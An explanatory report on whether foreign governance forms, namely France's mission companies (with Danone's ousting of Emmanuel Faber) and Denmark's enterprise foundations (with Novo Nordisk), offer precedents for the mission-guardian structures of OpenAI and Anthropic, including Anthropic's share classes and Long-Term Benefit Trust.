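# Foreign corporate governance structures as precedents for governing AI developers

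## How AI developers are controlled today, and what a borrowed structure would have to do

Corporate governance is the body of law, contract and custom that determines who directs a company and whose interests it serves. In most large American companies, the investors own the shares, elect the directors and receive the profits. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading US developers of advanced AI, differ in that each has given a separate body power over its board of directors, reasoning that AI could harm people who are neither its customers nor its investors. Such a body is a mission guardian, a person or organisation with the power to put a company's stated mission above its investors' wishes. The section on Reuters and *The Economist* discusses a critique of mission guardians by the legal scholars Fried and Reiter.

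Companies in Europe, Asia and Bermuda have worked under similar arrangements for decades. Some governments also hold special shares in companies they consider strategic, and officials have raised the same idea for AI. This history is relevant to questions that OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to have settled, such as what happens when the founders die, a hostile bidder appears or the guardian itself fails in its duty. Judging which parts apply requires a little company law and a clear account of the governance structures the two American developers have built.

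### Shareholders, directors and their duties

A company is a legal person, so it owns its assets, signs its contracts and owes its debts in its own name. People who invest in it receive shares. An ordinary share gives its holder a vote and a claim on profits, through dividends or a rising price. Shareholders vote on a few matters, chiefly the election of directors, mergers and changes to the charter, which is the company's founding document, but they do not manage the business. The board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions.

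Directors control property in which other people have the financial interest, so the law gives them fiduciary duties, which are enforceable obligations to act for someone else's benefit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty forbids them from using their position for their own ends. Courts in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, generally hold that directors of an ordinary for-profit company owe these duties to the company and its shareholders. Such directors may spend money on workers, neighbours or safety, but only if they can connect the spending to the shareholders' long-run interest.

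A public benefit corporation (PBC) relaxes that rule. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' interests with a stated public benefit. Anthropic's outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the board may pursue shareholders' financial interests alongside the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and the specific benefit named in the charter. In practice, the form allows directors to favor the mission more than it requires them to. Delaware's statute protects a director who makes an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve, so a board can choose almost any balance, including one that heavily favors profit. Ordinary shareholders also still elect the board and can replace directors who give the mission more weight than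 the shareholders want. A developer that wants the mission to prevail when investors disagree therefore has to change who elects the directors.

The law allows this because a company may issue classes of share with different rights. Suppose a company has 100 shares, each with an equal claim on profits, and its founder holds ten. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and the others carry one, the founder has a claim on a tenth of the profits but holds 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%. A company can also issue a share that has no claim on profits but lets its holder decide one question, such as who sits on the board.

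Four devices in the foreign cases build on this separation. A purpose trust holds property to carry out a purpose instead of for named beneficiaries. As in any trust, the trustees own the property but may not use it for themselves. An enterprise foundation is a non-profit with no owners that holds a controlling stake in a business. A golden share has little or no economic value but carries a veto or decisive votes on named matters. Co-determination is the legal right of employees to elect part of a company's board or to be consulted through works councils. OpenAI's structure comes closest to an enterprise foundation, while Anthropic's combines a purpose trust with something very like a golden share.

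### OpenAI: a guardian that lost, and its successor

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a capped return. The non-profit's board kept full control of the subsidiary, and investors had no vote on who sat on the board. The directors owed their duty to the mission of building AI that benefits humanity, and on paper they had unusually strong power to protect it.

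OpenAI's board used its power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying they had lost confidence in him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes the pressure that followed from Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, from venture capital firms and from OpenAI's own staff, who held equity in a company worth more than $80 billion. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him. The board reinstated Altman five days after dismissing him, and only one of the four directors kept a seat.

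The board's formal control was intact throughout. No court had found the dismissal unlawful, and no shareholder had outvoted the directors. The dismissal failed because the company's value lay in its staff and in Microsoft's money and computers, all of which could go elsewhere, so the directors had to choose between reversing themselves and governing an organisation with almost no staff. This is a single case, and the directors handled it badly. They gave the staff and the public very little explanation, and a better-prepared board might have held out. But it shows that a guardian's legal power to dismiss a chief executive has little effect if employees and investors side with the chief executive and are able to leave.

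OpenAI reorganised on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares in a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors received the rest. Separate governance rights let the Foundation appoint every director of OpenAI Group and remove any of them, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, which can require changes to a model or halt its release.

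In the United States, state attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI needed those of Delaware and California not to oppose its reorganisation. In return, it agreed that the PBC's mission would match the Foundation's, and that on questions of safety and security the PBC's directors would consider only that mission and disregard shareholders' returns. It also agreed that the Safety and Security Committee would keep its power to stop a release, and that OpenAI would notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

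The second of these undertakings goes well beyond what PBC law demands, because it requires directors to put one consideration first instead of balancing several. The separation between the two boards is weaker. At the reorganisation they consisted almost entirely of the same people, with Kolter as the exception, and directors who sit on both boards are unlikely to use the Foundation's power to remove themselves. The reorganisation also left the source of the 2023 pressure in place, since OpenAI still depends on employees who own shares and on investors who can refuse to invest more.

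### Anthropic as a listed company

Anthropic had more reason than most to study that failure, because seven former OpenAI employees had founded it in 2021. TIME reports that investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel over the Thanksgiving weekend, a few days after Altman's dismissal, whether the same could happen there, and that he told them it could not. Anthropic had by then created its own guardian, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a Delaware purpose trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as a body of five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, whose terms bar them from having any financial interest in the company.

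The trust's power grew in stages. Kingston, a business ethicist who followed the process, dates the decisive step to 14 April 2026, when the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and directors chosen by the trust became a majority. Seven months later Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic 2026), and trading opened on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and NDTV Profit describe the company's five classes of share, based on the prospectus, the legal document describing the offering.

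| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
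| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The single Class T share elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It carries no vote on other general business. The trustees do not set strategy and, as NDTV Profit points out, they cannot dismiss the chief executive. To remove him, they would need directors willing to do it, and might have to replace some of the present ones. The trust would therefore act more slowly than OpenAI's board did in 2023, but the decision would be made by directors who know the business and have time to prepare.

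The Class F share controls nearly every other shareholder vote, including the votes for the other three board seats. Its number of votes adjusts so that it always has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. If the Class A shares had ten billion votes, the Class F share would have about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then issued Class A shares with two billion more votes, the Class F share's total would rise to about 12.05 billion, so new investors can never dilute it. The founders own only about 10% of the company, by the Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), and their Class A shares add further votes to the 50.1%.

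Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC and a majority normally decides, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, does not control the share alone. If there is no majority, the Class F vote is generally split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, citing a September draft of the filing, reported that a founder leaves the group by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* traces the model to Palantir, a US software company with a similar founders' arrangement.

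Founder control ends if too few eligible founders remain. Libnanews reports that once there have been fewer than three for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The trust keeps its board seats, and the Class A holders decide the rest. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, directors will also move to staggered three-year terms at that point, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time, which makes it hard for a bidder to take control of the board quickly.

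Anthropic told investors that this model had no direct precedent among public companies, according to CNBC reporting relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. That may well be true of the combination of trustees with decisive shares and founders who outvote their investors, but each has a long history on its own. A fair amount of the foreign record concerns what happens when such arrangements conflict.

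### Who can end the trust

The strength of the trust's majority depends on who can take it away. By default, Delaware law gives a class of shares a separate vote on any charter amendment that would harm its special rights, so the trustees could block an amendment that weakened Class T. A power to override them must already be in the charter or the trust agreement, and Anthropic included one from the start, under which sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, objected that the company had not published the details and had never shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on an academic paper that found this supermajority power to be the key difference between Anthropic's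 guardian and OpenAI's, and judged Anthropic's the better model.

The listing changed who the stockholders are, and therefore what such a power means. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the October version of the filing closely in his newsletter thezvi, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He adds that the Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares that employees have pledged to charity, and that Class E expires when Class F does. Presumably, changes to the trust are among the "limited matters" on which Class E votes. Libnanews's account of the final prospectus is consistent with this. It says the Class T arrangement has its own conditions for amendment, separate from the general vote that the founders control, but does not list them. KSL also reports that the filing contemplates the disappearance of the Class T share, to "preserve long-term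 flexibility", and that the directors would still be subject to the PBC's public-benefit provisions if that happened.

It is reasonably clear, then, that people other than the trustees can end the trust's power. These accounts do not establish how many votes that takes or whether outside investors still have a part in it, so on present evidence it would be rash to call the trust either entrenched or powerless. If Mowshowitz is right, outside investors alone could no longer abolish the trust to get higher returns, but a chief executive backed by the staff would have a lawful vote on whether to abolish it. The same kind of coalition defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, though it had no such vote and could only threaten to leave.

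### Five questions for every case

OpenAI's and Anthropic's governance structures differ in almost every detail, but the strength of each company's guardian depends on the same few points. The following sections assess the foreign structures using five questions based on these points.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have chosen their own successors. In January 2026, for example, the trust announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court (Anthropic, 2026). The board of the OpenAI Foundation also fills its own vacancies. Self-selection keeps investors out, but it also leaves nobody outside to correct mission drift, the gradual replacement of a body's stated purpose by commercial or private aims. Mowshowitz already finds that the LTBT looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

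A guardian may hold a single veto, elect directors or give orders on particular matters. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop an individual model directly, while Anthropic's trustees can only change who sits on the board and wait for it to act. Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee, but that committee belongs to the company, not the trust.

The third question is who can remove the guardian or strip it of its powers. The answer may be a supermajority of shareholders, a court, a legislature or nobody. If nobody can remove the guardian, it is safe from investors, but the company is stuck with it even if it proves incompetent or corrupt.

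A purpose also needs someone to enforce it. In a trust for named people, a beneficiary who loses out can sue the trustees. Humanity cannot sue, so some purpose-trust laws require an enforcer to hold the trustees to the purpose. Anthropic's lawyers, quoted in the forum essay, wrote that the company itself can enforce its trust, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough, but these are the parties the trust exists to restrain. PBC law has the same gap, since only shareholders can sue over the balance of interests, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The two attorneys general who can enforce OpenAI's undertakings have no money at stake, but both are elected politicians with many other duties. The wording of the purpose can also change. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 charter promised AI for the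 "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions replaced with humanity's long-term benefit.

Anthropic's governance structure has passed one test of whether it can survive the need for outside capital. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised more than $107 billion around its listing. Seven technology companies provided $26 billion of that and accepted non-voting Class N shares, according to *Anthropic-IPO*, a German market report. Investors who want shares badly enough will evidently buy them without control, but they may be less willing later. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with nearly $70 billion due within twelve months, and had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.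 It will probably need lenders or investors again, and they can refuse to provide money whatever class of share they hold. OpenAI, which is reportedly considering a listing in 2027, may face this pressure sooner. One academic told Fortune that if the structure gets in the way of a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI return to the attorneys general and ask them to modify the 2025 agreement.

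## Danone and the French mission company

A company can also write a mission into its charter without giving anyone new power over its board. Since 2019, French law has let companies do this formally by becoming a *société à mission*, or mission company. The food group Danone was the first listed company to do so. Less than nine months later, its board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive who had championed the change. The case is a rare public test of a purpose clause that comes without control rights. Any public benefit corporation (PBC) whose ordinary shareholders elect the whole board has the same arrangement.

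### What the law requires

The mission company was created by the PACTE law, a wide package of French business reforms. The Senate removed the separate monitoring body and some of the checks on the mission from the bill. *Amendement n° 1061* (Dubost, 2019), from the deputy in charge of this part of the bill, restored them.

The final text, which French Business Law gives in English, sets five conditions. The company's statutes, the French equivalent of a charter, must state a purpose (*raison d'être*) and one or more social and environmental objectives that the company will pursue in its business. They must also provide for a mission committee that is separate from the board and includes at least one employee. An independent third party must verify that the company is carrying out the objectives. The company must declare its status to the clerk of the commercial court, who publishes it in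 the companies register.

The mission committee's only task is to monitor the mission. It may demand any document it needs and carry out any checks it considers appropriate, and it reports each year to the shareholders' meeting that approves the accounts. The law gives it no power to appoint a director, block a decision or dismiss a manager. Companies with fewer than 50 permanent employees may replace the committee with a single person, who can be an employee. The trade union confederation CFDT (2021) observed that the law says little about employees beyond their one guaranteed seat, although they are the people who carry out the mission. Shareholders, by contrast, vote on the mission at the start and receive the reports on it.

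The outside check is the more unusual part. According to French Business Law's *Article R210-21 of the French Commercial code*, the verifier must hold official accreditation, may see every relevant document and may inspect the company's sites. The first check normally takes place within 18 months of registration and later ones at least every two years, with longer intervals for small companies. For each objective, the verifier must conclude that the company is meeting it, that it is not, or that there is not enough evidence to tell. The company must post the latest opinion on its website and keep it there for at least five years.

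This check is weakened because the company writes the objectives against which the verifier judges it and, unless the statutes provide otherwise, its management appoints the verifier. The verifier can serve for up to six years at first and twelve in total. Carenews' *Sociétés à mission* (2026) reports that each company freely chooses its mission, indicators, targets, committee members and verifier. A food company that promises to "encourage healthier diets" will pass verification more easily than one that promises to cut the sugar in its yoghurts by a third by a set date.

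A bad report has no automatic consequence. Under *Article L210-11 of the French Commercial code* (French Business Law), the public prosecutor or any interested person may go to court if the verifier finds that the company is not respecting an objective, or if the company does not meet one of the legal conditions. The judge can then order the company to remove the words "société à mission" from all its documents and websites, and can attach a financial penalty to the order. The directors stay in office, and the company may keep selling the same products in the same way. It loses the right to advertise the status, which matters only to a company whose customers, staff or investors care about it.

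### The removal of Emmanuel Faber

Danone's shareholders adopted the status on 26 June 2020, with more than 99% in favour according to Danone's *Annual General Meeting of June 26, 2020* (2020). The new statutes contained a purpose based on the link between human health and the health of the planet, and a set of social, societal and environmental objectives. Danone also named a ten-member mission committee. According to Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Shareholders unanimously vote for Danone*, eight of the members were experts, mainly from international organisations, including Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, a former finance minister of Nigeria. Faber said Danone had "toppled the statue of Milton Friedman", the economist who had argued that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits.

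In January 2021, the activist fund Bluebell Capital Partners opened a campaign against Faber, according to IMD's *How family offices can support philanthropy*. Artisan Partners, a US investment firm and Danone's third-largest shareholder, also called for him to go. Together the two owned less than 6% of the company. The Conversation's *Danone’s CEO has been ousted for being progressive* quotes their complaint of "a combination of poor operational record and questionable capital allocation choices". Bluebell added that Danone under Faber had not struck the right balance between shareholder value and sustainability. The pandemic had cut Danone's sales to restaurants, and its reported revenue had fallen by 6.6% in 2020.

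In early March the board tried a compromise in which Faber would step down as chief executive but remain as non-executive chairman. Just Food reported that Artisan joined Bluebell in rejecting it. According to FoodNavigator's *Danone jettisons Faber as Chairman and CEO* (2021), the critics argued that it left Faber with too much power and would constrain the next chief executive. Faber had given them some reason to think so by promising to stick to his strategy.

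The compromise lasted two weeks. On 15 March 2021 the board decided that Faber would leave both posts, and Danone (2021) announced that Gilles Schnepp would become chairman immediately. Schnepp, a former chief executive of the electrical equipment maker Legrand, had joined the board only in December, and the two funds had publicly backed him for the chair, according to the news report *Danone board ousts boss Faber after activist pressure*. In the Reuters Breakingviews column *Danone CEO exit gives France governance upgrade*, Afanasieva pointed out that the funds had not needed a shareholder vote.

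Danone remained a société à mission after Faber left. At the annual meeting the following month, the mission committee, chaired by Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, presented its first report, and shareholders ratified Schnepp's place on the board (Danone, 2021). The committee reported again in April 2022, at the meeting where shareholders elected Antoine de Saint-Affrique, Faber's permanent successor as chief executive, to the board (Danone, 2022). In November 2025 the whole group also obtained B Corp certification, a private label that the non-profit B Lab awards and that a company can hold without being a société à mission.

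### Two readings of the case

Levillain, Hatchuel and colleagues (2022) note in *La gouvernance de la société à mission*, their interview study of the crisis, that many observers saw the dismissal as a sign that the new status was weak. French company law partly supports this reading. Changing a company's statutes takes two-thirds of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting, whereas a simple majority can remove a director at any time, and the board can dismiss its chairman and chief executive without consulting shareholders. Danone's mission was therefore much better protected than the man who had promoted it. Funds with under 6% of the shares had no realistic chance of repealing the mission, but they could press directors who would one day need other investors' votes to keep their seats.

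A fair objection is that the law was meant to protect a company's purpose, not its managers. A company with a mission still needs a competent chief executive, and if Faber was running the business badly, even a board wholly committed to the mission might have dismissed him. On this second reading, investors objected to poor results and did not try to change the mission. Most of the funds' public statements fit that account, as does the committee's continued work.

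Bluebell's remark about balance fits that account less well. A critic who says a chief executive gave too much weight to sustainability relative to shareholder value is objecting to how he interpreted the mission, even if the critic does not want to delete it. Investors also had little reason to attack the mission clause, because it did not require Danone to give up any particular amount of return and repealing it would have brought bad publicity. The clause's survival would be better evidence of its strength if keeping it had cost shareholders something.

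Danone (2026) reported like-for-like sales growth of 4.5% for 2025 and a rise in its recurring operating margin from 13.0% to 13.4%, although net profit fell by 9.7%. The growth in sales and margin is consistent with the critics' belief that better management could raise returns without abandoning the mission. But these results are not enough to determine whether the mission affects managers' decisions. That would require evidence of whether the new managers ever turned down a profitable course because of the objectives in the statutes.

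Both readings are probably right. The second better explains what the investors wanted, while the first describes what the structure allowed them to do. For an AI developer, what the structure allows matters more than the investors' motives. Its safety mission could stay unchanged while investors replaced the people who decide what it requires, perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety. Danone's mission committee had no control over the company, whereas OpenAI's board in 2023 had full legal control but could not use it. A foundation with most of the votes, a stronger arrangement common in Denmark, could have refused the two funds' demands.

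### Uptake and effects

French companies have adopted the form quickly. The CFDT counted 88 mission companies at the end of 2020 and more than 200 by early July 2021, so Faber's removal between those dates does not seem to have deterred others. By November 2026 there were over 2,600, according to Mediatico's *Sociétés à mission* (2026). That is still a tiny share of all French companies.

Compliance with the duty to publish has been poor. KPMG (2023) examined 50 mission companies and found that 56% of the reports left out the verifier's opinion, which the law requires companies to attach. *Hors-série : Nouveau rapport sur 5 années de société à mission*, from machineasens, a French newsletter on mission companies, searched the websites of 537 companies that had adopted a mission between late 2019 and May 2022 and found the opinion on only 24% of the sites. The figure was 13% among companies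 founded with a mission.

Of the opinions he could find, 78% were positive, so about 100 of the 537 companies, or fewer than one in five, had published a positive one. Nearly 30 opinions were not positive, which suggests that verifiers sometimes withhold approval even though management appoints them. But a company with a bad opinion has a motive to leave it off its website, so the true approval rate may be lower than 78%. He accepts that some companies had legitimate reasons for not publishing. He also stresses that no public authority checks whether mission companies follow the rules, and recommends that France appoint one.

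The most recent evidence on how mission companies behave is a study published on 3 November 2026 by the Communauté des entreprises à mission, an association that promotes the form, with KPMG and the engineering school Mines Paris-PSL. It draws on about 500 responses to two questionnaires, 40 interviews and an analysis of 500 missions. Mediatico reports that 38% of respondents said they had given something up for the mission. For 24% this included a client, and for 15% the sale of a product or service. Some 81% were satisfied with their revenue growth since becoming mission companies, and 67% with their operating earnings. Carenews summarises the economic findings as showing little effect on performance.

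The companies reported on themselves to an association with an interest in the answer, and neither report mentions a comparison with similar companies that had not adopted a mission. The 38% is still the most useful number, because turning away a client is a concrete act that respondents can remember. It suggests that a purpose clause can influence decisions when the people in charge believe in it. But companies choose the status voluntarily, so most respondents presumably had managers and owners who already favoured the mission. Danone's difficulty, by contrast, arose when important shareholders lost confidence in the manager.

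Ownership may explain why so few other cases have attracted notice. *Évolution de l'actionnariat dans les sociétés à mission* (Hollandts, Baudoux and colleagues, 2025) followed the shareholders of 102 mission companies from 2014 to 2021. It found that after companies adopted the status, ownership tended to become more concentrated and stable, and employees and public bodies held more of the shares. The study is exploratory, and since the law dates from 2019, it covers at most two years of the new status. It cannot show that the mission attracted steadier owners, because owners who already meant to stay may have been the ones who chose a mission.

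Academic work on the mission committee is more favourable about its expertise than its power. *Companies with Multiple Purposes* (Segrestin, Lévêque and Levillain, 2025) concludes that the committee's distinctive role is to oversee managers' decisions in light of the company's purpose, and that reporting and representing interest groups are secondary. *Dual Purpose Corporations and Boards Expertise* (Lévêque et al., 2025) compared 150 committee members with 226 directors at 20 companies. The directors mostly knew finance, management and risk control, while the committees knew far more about sustainability and science. The paper treats these kinds of expertise as complementary. However, the committee members, who are best able to judge the mission, can only advise those who make the decisions. The study does not establish how the two bodies behave when profit and purpose conflict.

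Reformers disagree about what to change. The association wants to give companies time to correct the problem when a verifier finds that they have missed an objective, which would soften an already mild sanction. The think tank Fondation Jean-Jaurès (2026) wants stricter rules that would require large companies to adopt a mission and debate it at their annual meetings. Under both proposals, shareholders would still elect the directors.

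### The French check and the Delaware report

Even so, French law requires more openness than Delaware's. A Delaware PBC must send its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The company writes this statement itself and need not publish it or have an outsider verify it unless its charter or bylaws require that. In France, an accredited outsider gives a verdict on each objective, and anyone should be able to read the verdict online.

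France and Delaware also differ in who can go to court and what they can challenge. In France any interested person can apply, which could include a campaign group or a competitor, but the most they can win is an order that the company stop calling itself a mission company. Delaware's stockholder suit is open to far fewer people and is hard to win, but it does let them challenge the directors' decisions.

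A US developer could write a French-style check into its charter, with two changes suggested by the French record. First, someone outside the company would have to make sure the verifier's opinions were published, since most French companies in the 537-company count had posted none. Second, management should not choose the verifier. French law already lets a company's statutes give that choice to someone else, and a developer with a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could give it to the trustees, who can replace directors if the opinion is unfavorable.

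## Novo Nordisk and the Danish enterprise foundation

Danone's board gave in to two funds that together owned less than 6% of the company. Investors would find it much harder to sway the board of Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic and Wegovy, because a foundation controls about 77% of the votes, even though other investors own about 72% of the capital. In 2025 the foundation used its votes to replace most of the board over the objections of some investors.

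The Novo Nordisk Foundation is an enterprise foundation, a form that has no owners and that Denmark relies on more than any other country does. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) report in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest corporations, including the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. The *FAQ* of Copenhagen Business School's Center for Corporate Governance puts the total at about 1,200 foundations, of which perhaps 100 matter to the economy. The form is the foreign structure most similar to the OpenAI Foundation, and economists have measured its results since the 1990s.

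### The legal form

A founder creates an enterprise foundation by giving it shares in the company. Danish law makes the gift irrevocable, so the founder cannot take the shares back and the foundation cannot return its endowment. Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, a review of the international research, treats irrevocability as the feature that separates enterprise foundations from co-operatives, mutual companies and family trusts. Only bankruptcy or, in theory, the state supervisor can end a foundation. Most founders made the gift late in life, instead of leaving the company to heirs or selling it. Tax was another reason for the gift. Pisani (2025) writes in *Danish Industrial Foundations* that Danish taxes in the mid-twentieth century made it uneconomic to keep a valuable company in private hands.

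A Danish enterprise foundation has no shareholders or members. Its board owes its duties to the foundation and to the purpose in its charter, which usually combines preserving the company with giving money to good causes. The foundation behind the paint maker Hempel, for example, must first secure the company's continuation and development on a sound business basis. It gives the remaining profits to cultural, social, scientific and other charitable causes. Danish law also allows a foundation to have no charitable purpose.

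The founder chooses the first board, and boards generally choose their own successors after that, as the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust do. At least a third of the board must be independent of the founder and the founder's family (Eldar and Ørberg 2026, *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*). Some charters give the choice to an outside body. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences, for instance, appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation. Thomsen reports that companies do about equally well under both methods, with self-electing boards slightly ahead if anything. This is mildly reassuring about self-selection, but the comparison concerns financial results, and a board could protect profits well and still neglect another purpose.

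Foundation directors receive a fixed fee and no share options, so they gain almost nothing personally when the company does well. According to Hansmann and Thomsen, directors of foundations that control listed companies earn about a third of what directors of listed companies earn. Shareholders cannot vote foundation directors out.

The Danish Business Authority, a government agency, supervises enterprise foundations. A foundation needs the agency's approval to change its charter or to take an extraordinary decision that might endanger its purpose. The agency can demand information and send in an outside auditor or lawyer. It can also replace board members, but rarely does. It reviews only whether the board has obeyed the law and the charter, so it cannot overrule a business decision. Donors in Denmark can also sue a foundation that fails its purpose, but Eldar and Ørberg expect most to complain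 to the agency instead, because lawsuits are expensive. Anthropic's trust has no comparable public supervisor.

### From the foundation to the listed company

Novo Nordisk grew out of two rival insulin producers founded in the 1920s. *Novo Nordisk and Foundation Ownership*, a paper on the company's history, describes how foundations came to own both producers and how the two sides combined in 1989 under the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The Foundation owns all of Novo Holdings, an investment company that holds the controlling stake in Novo Nordisk. The Foundation's board can therefore concentrate on grants and general policy while professional investors manage the shareholding.

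Novo Nordisk has two classes of shares. Novo Holdings owns all the A shares, which do not trade on any exchange. Each A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share, which the public can buy. The A shares make up about 24% of the capital, and Novo Holdings also owns B shares that make up about another 4%. This gives it roughly 28% of the capital and 77% of the votes.

How long such control lasts depends on how many new shares the company sells to other people. Suppose a foundation's shares are a fraction *a* of the capital and carry *k* votes each, while all other shares carry one vote. Its share of the votes is then

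*ka* / (*ka* + 1 − *a*).

The foundation has a majority of the votes if *ka* is greater than 1 − *a*, or equivalently if *a* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes per share, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9% of the capital. A foundation with 20% of the capital has 71% of the votes, and one with 10% still has 53%. At 8% of the capital, it has 47% of the votes and has lost majority control.

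Novo Holdings has slightly less voting power than the formula gives for a 28% stake, because some of its shares are ordinary B shares. But Novo Nordisk could still issue new B shares equal to about 1.7 times its present capital before Novo Holdings lost its voting majority, even if Novo Holdings bought none of them. A profitable drug company that funds research from its own earnings will probably never need to issue that many.

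An AI developer might issue enough new shares to end a foundation's voting majority. If the OpenAI Foundation's stake of about 26% consisted of shares with ten votes each, and all other shares had one, the foundation would have 78% of the votes today. It would lose its majority once OpenAI had issued enough one-vote shares to nearly triple its total. A fixed right to appoint directors, which the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust both have, works the same way whether its holder owns 26% of the company or 2%.

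The fixed right covers only the board, so the guardian has no say over a merger or a charter change unless the documents add one, whereas a foundation with most of the votes can block both. A guardian with almost no stake left also has little income of its own, and would have to ask the company or outside donors for money to hire experts and lawyers.

Investors may also refuse to buy shares with limited voting rights. Thomsen writes that institutional investors in Denmark have turned down such shares in recent decades, and that companies have stopped offering them. Most foundations that control listed companies through shares with extra votes therefore do so under older arrangements. Anthropic's listing suggests that American investors are more tolerant, at least when demand for the shares is strong.

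### The years when most foundations gave nothing

Denmark now supervises its enterprise foundations more strictly than it once did. In 1982 the government surveyed them and found that 64.4% had distributed nothing that year. The foundations had kept 78% of their income to strengthen their own finances. Eldar and Ørberg take these figures from the bill that became the foundations law of 1984.

It is hard to believe that nearly two-thirds of the foundations had good reasons to save in 1982, even though it was a poor year for the Danish economy. The people who would have received the grants could not complain, because they did not know they had missed out. The directors chose their own successors and had no shareholders to answer to. Mission drift is easiest under these conditions, and here the directors neglected the charity while they looked after the business.

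The rules now require foundations to make reasonable distributions, and the supervisor enforces them. Eldar and Ørberg describe a foundation that had earned high returns for years but given nothing away, citing fierce competition. The supervisor ordered it to start distributing. In another case, a company wholly owned by a foundation had distributed only 6% of its surplus, and only half of that went to the foundation's stated purposes. The foundation argued that the company was investing and making donations directly, but the supervisor told it to use its power as shareholder to obtain more. A third foundation spent all its income on a holiday home used mainly by its own directors, and had to sell it.

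Danish foundations awarded more than 12.6 billion kroner in 2019, over half of it for scientific research, according to official statistics cited by Pisani. The Novo Nordisk Foundation alone granted about $1.2 billion in 2024 and received about $0.8 billion in dividends that year from Novo Nordisk and its other investments.

The change is both encouraging and a warning for anyone designing a mission guardian. Despite irrevocable gifts and well-meaning charters, most boards did not keep to their charitable purposes until the state started checking. Officials could check grants because the amounts appear in the accounts, but they have no comparable figure for checking a promise to develop AI safely.

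### Financial performance

Thomsen concludes from the available studies that foundation-owned companies perform roughly as well as others, even though standard economic theory predicts that they will do badly. The theory predicts this because nobody who controls these companies profits personally from good management, no bidder can take over one that performs poorly, and the foundation has most of its wealth in a single business.

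Thomsen's 1996 study drew its sample from the 300 largest non-financial companies in Denmark between 1982 and 1992. It found no significant difference between foundation-owned companies and those owned by investors or families in sales growth or in return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of everything the company owns. The foundation-owned companies had steadier earnings and relied less on debt. Thomsen and Rose (2004) studied 171 companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange from 1996 to 1999, including 20 in which foundations held majority control. After adjusting for risk, they found that shareholders in those 20 had done as well as those in the rest.

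Both samples consist of big or listed companies, and results differ by company size. Børsting and colleagues (2014) covered every foundation-owned company in Denmark from 2000 to 2012, including many small ones, and found that on average they earned a lower return on assets than other companies. Large foundation-owned companies did better than other companies of their size, but small ones did worse. Kuhn and Thomsen (2015) found that spending on research was associated with better results in foundation-owned companies but not in others. A leading AI developer is large and spends heavily on research, so in these respects it resembles the foundation-owned companies that did well.

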